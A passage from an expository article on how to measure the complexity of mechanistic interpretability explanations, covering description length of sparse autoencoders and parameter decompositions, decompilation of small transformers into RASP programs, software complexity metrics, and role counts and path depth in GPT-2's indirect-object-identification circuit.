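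The 1,744-bit description isn't the shortest either. Because the classifier is linear, multiplying the two animal matrices gives one matrix with 2 rows and 32 columns. That leaves 128 parameters and 7 boxes and wires, or 1,136 bits. The framework would accept this as a refinement of the single matrix, since the outputs are the same. But the shorter description omits the four intermediate numbers, so if the network does compute them, it leaves out a step of the mechanism. A search for the fewest bits will remove such steps whenever it can, unless the faithfulness requirement covers the internal steps as well as the outputs.

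### The cost of a dictionary

Description length also applies to a network's activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used it to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Alice tells Bob which features are active and how strongly, and Bob adds them up. If *L*₀ features are active out of a dictionary of *D*, and each strength takes *B* bits, the message needs at most about

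*L*₀ (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits.

One SAE for GPT-2 small had 25,000 features, of which 65 were active on a typical token. Identifying the active features and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376. This slightly overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE captures only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations.

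It also assumes that Bob already has the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the count because its size is fixed, while the rest of the message grows with the amount of data. The dictionary has 25,000 × 768, or 19.2 million, numbers. If each number takes 8 bits, the SAE saves bits overall only after about 39,000 tokens. A whole corpus has far more tokens than that, but for somebody who only wants to understand how the model closes a string, the dictionary could be most of the message.

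Leaving out the dictionary's own description length matters most in an extreme case the researchers consider, a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature is active at a time, so no description could be sparser. They give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives about 2,006, less than half the bits needed for the raw activations. The result is this low only because the formula omits the bits needed to describe the dictionary's 50,257¹²⁸ entries.

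Description length can still give better results than counting active features. In feature splitting, for example, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specialised ones. Suppose features A and B are each active 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other. An SAE could add a third feature for "A and B together" and use the original two only when one applies without the other. This reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so a count always favours adding the third feature. But specifying which features are active now takes 0.954 bits on average instead of 0.938, so description length favours keeping only the original two. If A and B nearly always occurred together, a feature for the pair would save bits and make more sense to a reader.

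Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many sizes and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries with many active features produced dots and fragments, and large dictionaries with few active features produced what looked like whole memorised digits. Dictionaries in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes. Most people would choose strokes, although the researchers judged this by looking at samples and didn't test any readers.

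Besides compression, they require independent additivity, which means a reader can understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. Otherwise, a reader might have to consider every pair of features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs.

### Describing the weights of a language model

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied MDL to the weights, which perform the computation, rather than to the activations it produces. They argue that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, since one mechanism can span many neurons and several layers. Their method splits the network's parameters into components, which it trains to add up to the original parameters, to be simple, and to keep the number used on any one input as small as possible.

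"Simple" here means low rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, so two lists of numbers specify it. For a 768 × 768 matrix, that is 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824, and each additional rank adds another 1,536. The sum of the ranks of the components in use is therefore a rough description length for the parameters the network needs on that input.

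Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One model computed more functions than it had neurons, so a neuron-by-neuron account could not have separated the functions.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extends the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method splits 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. After training, 9,972 of them had a noticeable role, and the model needs an average of about 205 at each position in the text.

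Whether 205 subcomponents make a short explanation depends on whether Bob already has the dictionary. If he does, naming them out of 9,972 takes only about 1,440 bits. If he doesn't, Alice must send their contents, which are 1,536 to 3,840 numbers each, or 0.3 to 0.8 million in total. That is 1 to 3 per cent of the model's 28 million non-embedding parameters, to explain one position in one text.

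The description is also lossy. When the model runs with only the subcomponents that the method marks as needed, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training compute, so the 205 subcomponents describe a noticeably weaker model.

Using few parts per input isn't enough by itself. The paper gives a counterexample in which each training example has its own component, chosen to reproduce the right output. Every input then needs exactly one component, but the decomposition is a lookup table that doesn't explain how the model works. The SAE dictionary with an entry for every text has the same flaw. To rule this out, the method requires that the output is preserved when any combination of unneeded subcomponents is removed, including combinations chosen adversarially to change the output.

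Counting active parts also doesn't favor splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs, because each input would still need one of the halves. The method therefore adds a penalty roughly proportional to *f* log₂ *f*, where *f* is how often the model needs the subcomponent. A subcomponent needed half the time then gets a larger penalty than two subcomponents, each needed a quarter of the time, get combined.

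The justification comes from the number of bits needed to store a subcomponent accurately. Rounding a number to *b* bits leaves an error proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, which does a little harm every time the model uses that subcomponent. The subcomponents used most often therefore need more bits to keep the total harm below a fixed limit. For example, if the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one more bit per number. The researchers say they chose this form largely by experiment, and that other measures of simplicity might work better.

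### Grouping parts by description length

A mechanism usually involves several weight matrices, while each subcomponent belongs to only one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses description length to decide which subcomponents to group together. For a division into *k* groups, the cost is

Σ *s*ᵢ (log₂ *k* + α *r*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the number of positions that need group *i*, and *r*ᵢ is its total rank. A position needs a group if it needs any subcomponent in it.

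The two terms correspond to two kinds of reader. Someone studying the model on a whole dataset learns the dictionary once, then needs log₂ *k* bits to identify each group used. Someone looking at a single input has to read the contents of every group it uses, so the number of bits grows with rank. The coefficient α sets the weight of the second term. Larger groups leave the first reader with fewer to identify, but the second may have to read a whole group when they need only one of its subcomponents.

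The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups two at a time, usually choosing one of the merges that save the most bits. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped saving bits.

How many groups result depends on α. Take two subcomponents that the model needs equally often, and let *c* be the probability that it needs one given that it needs the other. If there are many groups, merging the two saves bits when

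α < [*c* / (1 − *c*)] × (log₂ *k*) / 2.

With 10,000 groups and α = 6.6, the algorithm merges pairs that occur together at least half the time. With α = 60, they must occur together about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't tune α carefully, so the number of groups in their model isn't a reliable count of its mechanisms. They rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

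Another limitation is that the method groups subcomponents based only on whether the model needs them at the same position in the text. In the string-closing circuit, the two neurons act at the opening quote, while the attention head's query and output act at the end of the string. Nothing in the algorithm would put them in one group, although anyone explaining the circuit would describe them together.

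### Compressible weights are not a short explanation

A separate line of research measures how far one can compress a model's weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, study the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. The parameter settings near the trained ones that increase the loss by at most ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ. Specifying a point inside the region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

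If a model has two parameters and the loss rises quadratically when either one changes, λ is 1. For ε = 1/256, specifying the parameters then takes about 8 bits. If one of them has no effect, λ is ½ and about 4 bits are enough. λ is half the number of parameters when none are redundant, but neural networks have so much redundancy that λ can be far lower.

The paper connects λ to MDL with a theorem. If the data come from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, a two-part code can transmit *n* data points using only about λ log *n* more than the ideal code. Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection by rounding the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer distinct values, until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more values, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (*R*² = 0.98).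 This agreement supports the estimates, though they are sensitive to the settings of the estimation method, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer.

Unlike edge counts, the LLC doesn't depend on how a researcher divides the network into nodes. But it doesn't depend on the explanation either. A full list of the model's multiplications and a one-sentence account of its string-closing circuit describe the same weights, so λ is the same for both. Compressing the weights doesn't make the network easier to understand, even though storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size of the file.

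### What Bob already knows

An explanation's description length depends on what its receiver already knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore write |*E*|_*B* for the number of bits in explanation *E* given a background theory *B*.

For a small circuit, an explanation in English can be longer than a list of the circuit's edges. The sentence "find the opening quote, copy its type" takes about 300 bits at 8 bits per character, while naming the edges takes 160 to 196 bits. Almost any reader would still prefer the sentence, because it relies on things people know, such as what a quote is and what copying means. The list of edges is meaningless without the model's weights. Ranking the two by length is therefore misleading, because they assume readers with different background information.

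One response is to measure the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program describes. Shaw and colleagues caution that this difference is negligible only when the data are complex enough. A circuit explanation of a few hundred bits may well be too small for that, since translating between two languages could take more bits than the explanation itself. Standard description length also assumes a receiver with unlimited computing power, which *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* acknowledges is a poor model of a person.

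Even with a fixed code and a fixed reader, measuring the description length of the parameters can be misleading, because parameters that take few bits to describe may perform a computation that takes many. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a theoretical construction in which 64 small circuits share layers only 21 neurons wide. Some groups of eight circuits start from the same neurons, and the sum of the matrices in such a group still has rank one. That sum takes no more numbers to write down than any one of the eight matrices, but a reader would have eight circuits to understand. The penalty on frequently used subcomponents is meant to catch this case, and the researchers say there may be other such cases they haven't identified.

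The same paper's circuit diagrams record how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones on a given input, but they don't give the function that connects them, including how a neuron's nonlinearity combines several subcomponents that feed it. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a diagram alone. A complete explanation would have to state those functions. The 1,440 bits for naming the subcomponents don't cover this, and neither does the much larger number for writing out their weights.

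## How short a program does the circuit reduce to?

A graph can be large even when the algorithm behind it is short. A graph whose edges are specific to token positions grows with the length of the text, while a program can handle any length with the same lines of code. We could therefore measure an explanation's complexity by the length of a program that does what the circuit does.

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program (the Kolmogorov complexity) in general, but researchers can choose a small programming language that suits transformers and look for a short program in it. RASP is a family of such languages, in which each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A compiler can turn a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues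 (2026) trained ordinary small transformers and decompiled them into programs in a dialect called D-RASP.

### Four lines for nested brackets

One of their models learned to recognise strings of brackets nested at most four deep. An "a" opens a bracket and a "b" closes one. After each symbol, the model has to output every symbol that could come next, including a marker for the end of the string. With simpler names and notation, the extracted program has these four lines:

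```
1. shares = aggregate(scores: none, values: token)
2. verdicts = element_wise_op(shares)
3. outputs = project(verdicts, matrix: identity)
4. allowed = sigmoid(outputs)
```

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position in the text, `token` is a list of numbers with a 1 for the token at that position and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. `pos` does the same for position numbers. Four operations then build new variables:

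- `select` compares positions, as an attention head's queries and keys do. For the current position *i* and a position *s* no later than *i*, it computes the score *q*(*i*)ᵀ *A* *k*(*s*), where *q* and *k* are two variables and *A* is a matrix.
- `aggregate` turns these scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of a variable over all positions up to *i*. Line 1 uses no scores, so every position gets equal weight and `shares` holds the proportion of each token so far.
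- `element_wise_op` applies some function to the variables at a single position, as an MLP layer does.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible output. In line 3, this is the identity matrix, which leaves the numbers unchanged.

Line 4 converts each score into a probability that the symbol is allowed.

Most of the algorithm is in line 2. Huang and colleagues ran its function on sample inputs to see what it does. If *a*, *b* and *m* are the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start-of-string marker, the function allows another opening bracket when *a* − *b* < 4*m*, a closing bracket when *a* > *b*, and the end of the string when *a* = *b*.

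For example, after "aab" the model has seen four tokens including the marker, so *a* = ½, *b* = ¼ and *m* = ¼. Another bracket may open because ½ − ¼ is less than 4 × ¼. A bracket may also close, but the string can't end yet. Because the marker occurs exactly once, comparing the other proportions with *m* is equivalent to counting brackets. A long list dilutes the average in Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit, but here the marker's share shrinks at the same rate as the brackets', so the comparison still works.

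### From 16 million lines to three

The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier components, and the program has a separate variable for each route information can take to reach it. A model with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Four of the lines are `select` lines, because the query and the key can each depend on either the token or the position.

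The number of lines grows rapidly with depth. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers, counting a separate MLP function for each input. Each head has a `select` line for every pair of variables available to it, so the last layer alone has 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, `select` lines. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with the same number of heads.

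The rewriting is exact only if layer normalisation is linear. Standard layer normalisation isn't, because it rescales the activations at each position by how spread out they are, which mixes the separate contributions. The method replaces it with a fixed scaling, and the researchers check whether the model still behaves the same way.

The second step prunes the program with trained on-off switches, as Gao and colleagues did, but puts the switches on connections instead of nodes. A connection that is off supplies a learned constant, the same at every position. The method first prunes whole components, then the routes through the remaining ones, and finally the pairs of queries and keys, so all 16 million lines never have to be written out.

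The third step replaces learned matrices and functions with named primitives from a library. For example, `k==q` makes a head attend to positions where the key matches the query, and `k==q-1` makes it attend to the previous position. A "harden" function sets the largest number in a list to 1 and the rest to 0. The method keeps a primitive if the program still matches the model well enough. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If nothing fits a function, a person has to work out what it does from its inputs and outputs.

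Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the percentage of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counts. A single mismatch at one of these positions fails the input. Decompilation succeeds if some program reaches at least 90 per cent, and they then take the shortest such program. Match accuracy measures agreement with the model, whose answers may be wrong.

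They trained models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier theory had linked short RASP programs to length generalisation, which means that a model keeps working on inputs longer than any it saw in training. The results mostly support this link:

| | Tasks | Models that generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Decompiled among the rest |
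|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

(The table uses the model that generalised best on each task.)

One of the algorithmic tasks is to find the most frequent character in a string. Huang and colleagues decompiled two models for it, the one-layer model with 56 lines and the four-layer model with 16,201,616 lines. Both reduced to the same three lines, which calculate each character's proportion of the string and use it as that character's output score.

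Programs can also be more consistent across training runs than edge counts. When the researchers trained the one-layer model ten times from different random starting points, pruning gave seven different graphs, but all ten models had the same program. A program doesn't record which head or layer performs an operation, so moving the operation elsewhere doesn't change it. On the sorting task, however, ten models had the same pruned graph but gave two different programs, because the last step also affects the result.

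### Copying a string

In the unique-copy task, the model sees a string in which no token repeats, followed by a separator, and has to reproduce the string. Here the program uses `select` and `aggregate` twice:

1. The first pair uses `k==q-1` to fetch the token just before each position and stores it in `a1`.
2. The second pair uses `k==q` to find the position where `a1` matches the current token, then fetches the token at that position.

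Suppose the string contains 14, 23, 6 and the model has just written 23. The position of the 6 has 23 stored in `a1`, so the model writes 6 next. A constant term makes it output the end marker when nothing else has a high score. (There is also some special treatment of the markers.)

Huang and colleagues contrast this program with a circuit that specifies token positions. The match could be anywhere in the string, so each of the *n* output steps needs a connection to each of the *n* input positions. That makes about 2,500 connections for a string of 50 tokens and 22,500 for 150, all doing the same thing. The program covers both lengths with one `select` and one `aggregate`.

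This comparison is somewhat unfair to circuits. Circuits that don't distinguish token positions, such as Gao and colleagues', don't grow with the input either. Huang and colleagues' first round of pruning also produces circuits of this kind. The program's advantage over these circuits is that it also describes what each part does. A circuit for unique copy would show that the second head reads from the first, but not that the first fetches the previous token.

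### What one line can contain

The number of lines is a good measure only if lines are about equally hard to understand, and in D-RASP they are not. Huang and colleagues decompiled a model that copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, both at the end of training and at an earlier checkpoint. Both programs have nine lines, but the researchers call the earlier one simpler. It makes two simple comparisons, one for each token in the pair, and adds the scores. The later program combines the current token and the two before it into a single variable, with a separate entry for every possible triple. The vocabulary has 16 ordinary tokens, so this variable has at least 4,096 entries, and the matrix that compares it with itself has more than 16 million.

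The sorting program has only five lines, but the first contains a matrix with over 22,000 entries, which favours numbers slightly larger than the current one. The third line contains a function that no primitive in the library could replace. The researchers concluded from sample inputs that this function picks the largest entry in a list, or the end marker if no larger number is left to write. A reader has to trust this summary or study the function themselves.

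In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLP functions. Replacing a large matrix with `k==q` makes a line far easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the line count.

Primitives can also make a program less faithful. One model had to find the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings. Its pruned program agreed with it on 92 per cent of inputs, but after the method inserted primitives, agreement fell to 80 per cent, below the researchers' own requirement. (Averaged over all the decompiled models, the primitives made no difference to agreement.)

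Program length depends on the library, just as description length depends on the code. If the library included a `sort` primitive, the sorting program might shrink to a line or two without the model becoming any simpler.

Program length depends even more on the language. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers under constraints that let them convert each one directly into Python. One of these models sorted sequences of up to eight tokens, and its program had about 300 lines, not counting the weights that choose the final answer. It is longer than Huang and colleagues' five lines partly because its algorithm uses many heuristics, such as making 1 a more likely output near the beginning if the input contains a 1. Notation also adds length. In a program for another task, a head attends to the previous position, which D-RASP writes as `k==q-1`.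 The Python version has eight separate branches for different positions, so a program can be as repetitive as a graph.

### Readable lines, unreadable programs

A person can understand every line of a program without understanding the program as a whole. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied models of the kind Friedman and colleagues introduced. One task was to list the distinct values in a sequence from most to least frequent. Two of the programs for this task each had over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 attention and MLP components.

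The researchers could explain individual mistakes. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but one program answered 4, 4, 1. They found a line that correctly counted four 4s. At the second output position, this count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 but the score for 4 by only 1.4, which put 4 ahead. They did not recover the full ranking algorithm in either program, even though they could read all the code.

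A readable program also makes it easier to find errors that testing misses. Another of Lee and colleagues' programs counted how often each value occurs in a sequence, and it got every answer right on a random test set. But given seven 4s, it answered six. It had counted to seven correctly, but seven wasn't among its possible outputs because no training example had needed that answer. Match accuracy has the same weakness when researchers measure it on random inputs, as Huang and colleagues do, because a short program can agree with the model on nearly all of them and still be wrong about rare ones.

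Friedman and colleagues ask whether long programs are easier to understand than networks. They note that a reader can trace how information flows through a program and use ordinary debugging tools, but that the programs can still be complicated and unintuitive. For harder tasks, they suggest reading a program as a collection of separate features rather than as a single algorithm.

### When no short program turns up

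Decompilation probably fails in some cases because the model is complex. Huang and colleagues tested six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer ones. Erratic behaviour on long inputs might be the only reason a program doesn't match such a model, so they repeated the decompilation using only short inputs. Three of the models could then be decompiled. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero once layer normalisation was linear, which suggests that their mechanisms are complicated even where they give the right answers.

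But the method also failed to decompile five models that got every test string right, at all lengths up to 150. These models depended on layer normalisation in a way that a fixed scaling couldn't reproduce. One of them recognised brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so it would be strange if depth three had no simple algorithm. A failure shows only that this method found no short D-RASP program, and a different method or language might find one.

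Even when the reduction succeeds, the program's length reflects the model more than the task. The program for depth four has four lines, but the one for depth two has nine. The depth-two model gives unequal weight to opening and closing brackets, and the extra lines help to correct for this.

Each of these models learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because its training data are so varied. But it might still contain short programs for particular tasks. The unique-copy program works the same way as induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models.

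### What software engineers found

Software engineers have tried to measure the difficulty of programs for decades, and their measures apply to decompiled programs as well. The simplest is the number of lines of code. Another is Halstead volume, which *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study* (2014) defines using operators (such as + or ==) and operands (such as variables and constants). If a program has *L* of these in total and *n* distinct ones, its volume is

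*V* = *L* log₂ *n*.

The expression `k == q - 1` has two operators and three operands, all different, so its volume is 5 log₂ 5, or about 11.6. The volume is roughly the number of bits needed to write out the symbols, so it is a simple kind of description length.

Cyclomatic complexity measures branching instead. *Curriculum Learning for Small Code Language Models* (2024) gives the formula

*CC* = *E* − *N* + 2*P*,

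where *N* is the number of nodes in a graph of the program's possible execution paths, *E* is the number of edges and *P* is the number of disconnected parts, usually 1. For a single function, this equals the number of decisions plus one. The Python rule with eight branches therefore scores 9. D-RASP has no branches at all, so every D-RASP program scores 1, whether it has 3 lines or 16 million.

Researchers still use these measures to grade code. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026), for example, sorts functions into difficulty levels mainly by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. The evidence that such measures predict human understanding is weak. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) describes an experiment in which 63 developers tried to understand pieces of code. None of the 121 metrics tested correlated significantly with comprehension, as measured by how long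 the developers took and how well they did.

Other studies had conflicting results. According to *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020), cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth correlated significantly with how well students traced code in a Java exam, but an experiment with graduate students doing maintenance tasks found no correlation between software measures and comprehension. In a third study, programmers concentrated less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity, and lines of code had the weakest correlation with concentration.

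Cognitive Complexity, a newer metric designed to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow, has done better. It can rank two pieces of code in the opposite order from cyclomatic complexity. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* reports that an evaluation found it reliably predicts how long programmers need to understand code and how difficult they say it is. But *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that the same code can be harder for one programmer than another, which no score based only on the code can capture.

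These results suggest that a five-line circuit program may not be easier to understand than a ten-line one. This is a greater concern for D-RASP than for ordinary code, because a matrix with 22,000 entries adds nothing to a program's cyclomatic complexity and counts as only one operand in its Halstead volume, just like the number 1.

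## How many distinct roles are there, and how long is the chain of steps?

Two circuits with the same number of components can take very different amounts of explaining. A reader has only one job to learn if all the components do the same thing, but many if each does something different. The amount of explaining also depends on whether the components work in parallel or each needs the result of the one before. Researchers can measure both the number of distinct jobs and the length of the chain without first reducing the circuit to a program.

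### The roles in a 26-head circuit

One of the tasks in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is to work out who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small does this task, which they call indirect object identification. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads and sorted the heads into seven classes by functional role, meaning the job a head does in the algorithm. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

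| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Find the earlier mention of a repeated name and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
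| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Seven can overstate the variety if most heads belong to a few classes. One way to allow for this is to calculate an effective number of roles. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the heads belongs to class *i*, the entropy of the class sizes is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

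and the effective number of roles is 2ᴴ. With seven equally large classes it would be 7. Here *H* is 2.64 bits, so the effective number is 6.2. (This calculation is only an illustration, and Wang and colleagues don't use it.) *H* is also the average number of bits it takes to say which class a head belongs to, so labelling all 26 heads takes about 69 bits.

The effective number of roles can fall when a circuit gains spare copies of a part, even though a reader has just as many roles to learn. With 16 backup heads instead of 8, it would fall to 5.1. The plain count would still be 7, so it is better for counting repeated parts only once.

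Both numbers give every role the same weight, however hard it is to understand. One sentence is enough to explain a previous-token head. The S-inhibition heads need a much longer explanation, and Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why these heads attend where they do.

### Testing whether two components do the same job

Wang and colleagues found the classes by intervening on the model with a method they call path patching. They run the model on one prompt but replace a head's output with its output on a prompt with different names. The replacement reaches later components only along a chosen route, such as the direct route to the name movers' queries. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops, that route matters. They measure the preference as the difference between the two names' logits (the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities), which averages 3.56.

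Two heads can affect the same later component without doing the same job, so each class also needs its own test. For the name movers, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

A different test showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads together pass on mainly position information. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which the names were in different positions. This reduced the preference for the right name by at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization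 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the two classes' functions as similar.

But the researchers patched both classes at once, so the experiment doesn't show that one could replace the other. A stricter test substitutes one component's output for another's. Gao and colleagues did this in their bracket-counting circuit when they replaced the layer 3 signal with a function of the layer 2 signal.

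Heads can also share a role on one task but not on others. Induction heads normally continue repeated sequences, as Huang and colleagues' unique-copy program does. Two of the four induction heads in this circuit do that on random repeated tokens, but on this task the circuit uses their output to locate a name. One of the duplicate-token heads doesn't stand out on random repeated tokens, although in ordinary text it attends to the earlier mention of a repeated name.

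### Backup heads and heads with two jobs

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Of these other heads, they kept the eight that had an effect above 2 per cent and weren't already in another class, a cut-off they call arbitrary. These eight form the largest class, so its size depends on a threshold, just as edge counts do.

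The backup heads also behave differently from one another before the ablation. Four closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first mention of the subject, and one attends to the second mention. Depending on how we group the heads, the same circuit has between five and ten roles:

| Grouping | Roles | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| The published classes | 7 | 6.2 |
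| Backup heads left out | 6 | 5.8 |
| Backup heads split into their four behaviours | 10 | 9.1 |
| Backup heads merged with name movers, and duplicate-token heads with induction heads | 5 | 4.1 |

Whether to include the backup heads depends on what the explanation is for. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit with no backup or negative heads, which has only five roles. Its average preference for the right name was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Someone who wants to explain how the model normally completes the sentence might well choose the smaller circuit. But it doesn't predict well what happens when parts of the model are missing. When random sets of heads were removed from both, the full model did much better than the 13-head circuit.

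A single head can also have more than one job. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. To separate them, the researchers built prompts in which either signal was reversed, or in which the name was unrelated to the original. The preference for the right name was then roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal is 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. For example, a correct position with a reversed name gives about 1.3 (the measured value was 1.77). Counting the two signals separately adds an eighth role without adding a head.

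None of these counts include the MLP layers. Removing every MLP layer after the first makes the model prefer the wrong name, but Wang and colleagues left the layers' roles to future work.

### Five tags for every component

The number of roles also depends on how broadly we define them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, use only five. They labelled all 163 components in the circuits of 84 small transformers, whose algorithms are known because each model was trained to follow a RASP program. Every component gets exactly one tag:

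- An **indicator** (15 components) detects a property of one token and outputs a yes-or-no signal.
- A **mapper** (72) turns a single input into some other value, separately at each position.
- A **combiner** (33) merges two or more signals into one.
- An **aggregator** (32) summarises several positions, for example as a count or a fraction.
- A **router** (11) moves content from one position to another.

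One of these models, like Miller and colleagues' tiny compiled transformer, computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. Its MLP layer, tagged as an indicator, detects each x, and an attention head, tagged as an aggregator, averages the results. Replacing the MLP layer's output at an x with its output at another letter changed the answer almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed, so the indicator tag can be checked without path patching.

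In this taxonomy, attention heads can only be aggregators or routers, so the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit would have at most two roles. Most of them move information rather than summarise it, so the effective number of roles would probably be close to one. Khan and colleagues designed the tags for their own benchmark and don't propose using them to count roles. In that benchmark, AI agents assigned the tags more accurately than they described the components in words. Khan and colleagues also say the list isn't meant to cover everything transformer components do.

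Broad tags make explanations look simple by moving the complexity inside each role. A component tagged as a mapper might double a number or look it up in a table of arbitrary values. In the string-closing circuit, the first MLP layer would get one tag, although one of its neurons detects quotes and the other classifies them. A role count is only useful alongside the definitions of the roles, and the bits needed to write those definitions should count toward the explanation's complexity.

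### Paths through a small graph

A list of roles also doesn't show how the components depend on each other. For this we need a graph, and the main classes in Wang and colleagues' circuit make a convenient one. The name movers read the names from the input and a signal from the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads read from the duplicate-token and induction heads. The induction heads read from the input and the previous-token heads, and the other two classes read only from the input. (This simplified graph leaves out the negative and backup heads.) There are four paths from input to output:

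1. input → name movers → output
2. input → duplicate-token → S-inhibition → name movers → output
3. input → induction → S-inhibition → name movers → output
4. input → previous-token → induction → S-inhibition → name movers → output

The longest path goes through four classes. If we draw each head separately and let every head feed every head in the next class, there are 3 + 36 + 48 + 96 = 183 paths, but the longest still goes through four heads. Redundant copies of heads therefore increase the number of paths quickly without making the longest path longer.

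Composition depth is the number of steps someone has to follow in sequence. It equals the length of the longest path if each head counts as one step. D-RASP would split each head into a `select` and an `aggregate`, giving eight steps. Wang and colleagues summarize the algorithm in three steps: find the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one left. Like an edge count, depth depends on the unit we choose.

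### Why the number of layers is a poor guide

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps a circuit can have, but a circuit may use far fewer. The 26 heads are spread from the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers to the last, but only four of them have to act in sequence. The string-closing circuit uses no components between the first MLP layer and the attention head in layer 10.

A model can also do the same job in different numbers of steps. Duplicate-token heads locate the earlier "John" in one step, while the previous-token and induction heads need two. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* calls architectural depth an implementation choice, because one can flatten a multi-layer computation or spread a shallow one over more layers. For example, Huang and colleagues' one-layer and four-layer models for finding the most frequent character reduced to the same three lines.

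Flattening a computation has a price, however. Suppose a circuit has to decide whether the number of 1s among 16 bits is even or odd. It can do this in one step by looking up all 16 bits in a table, or in several steps that each combine a few bits:

| Arrangement | Steps in sequence | Components | Inputs to each | Rows in each table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 1 | 1 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Tree of fours | 2 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
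| Tree of pairs | 4 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| Chain of pairs | 15 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

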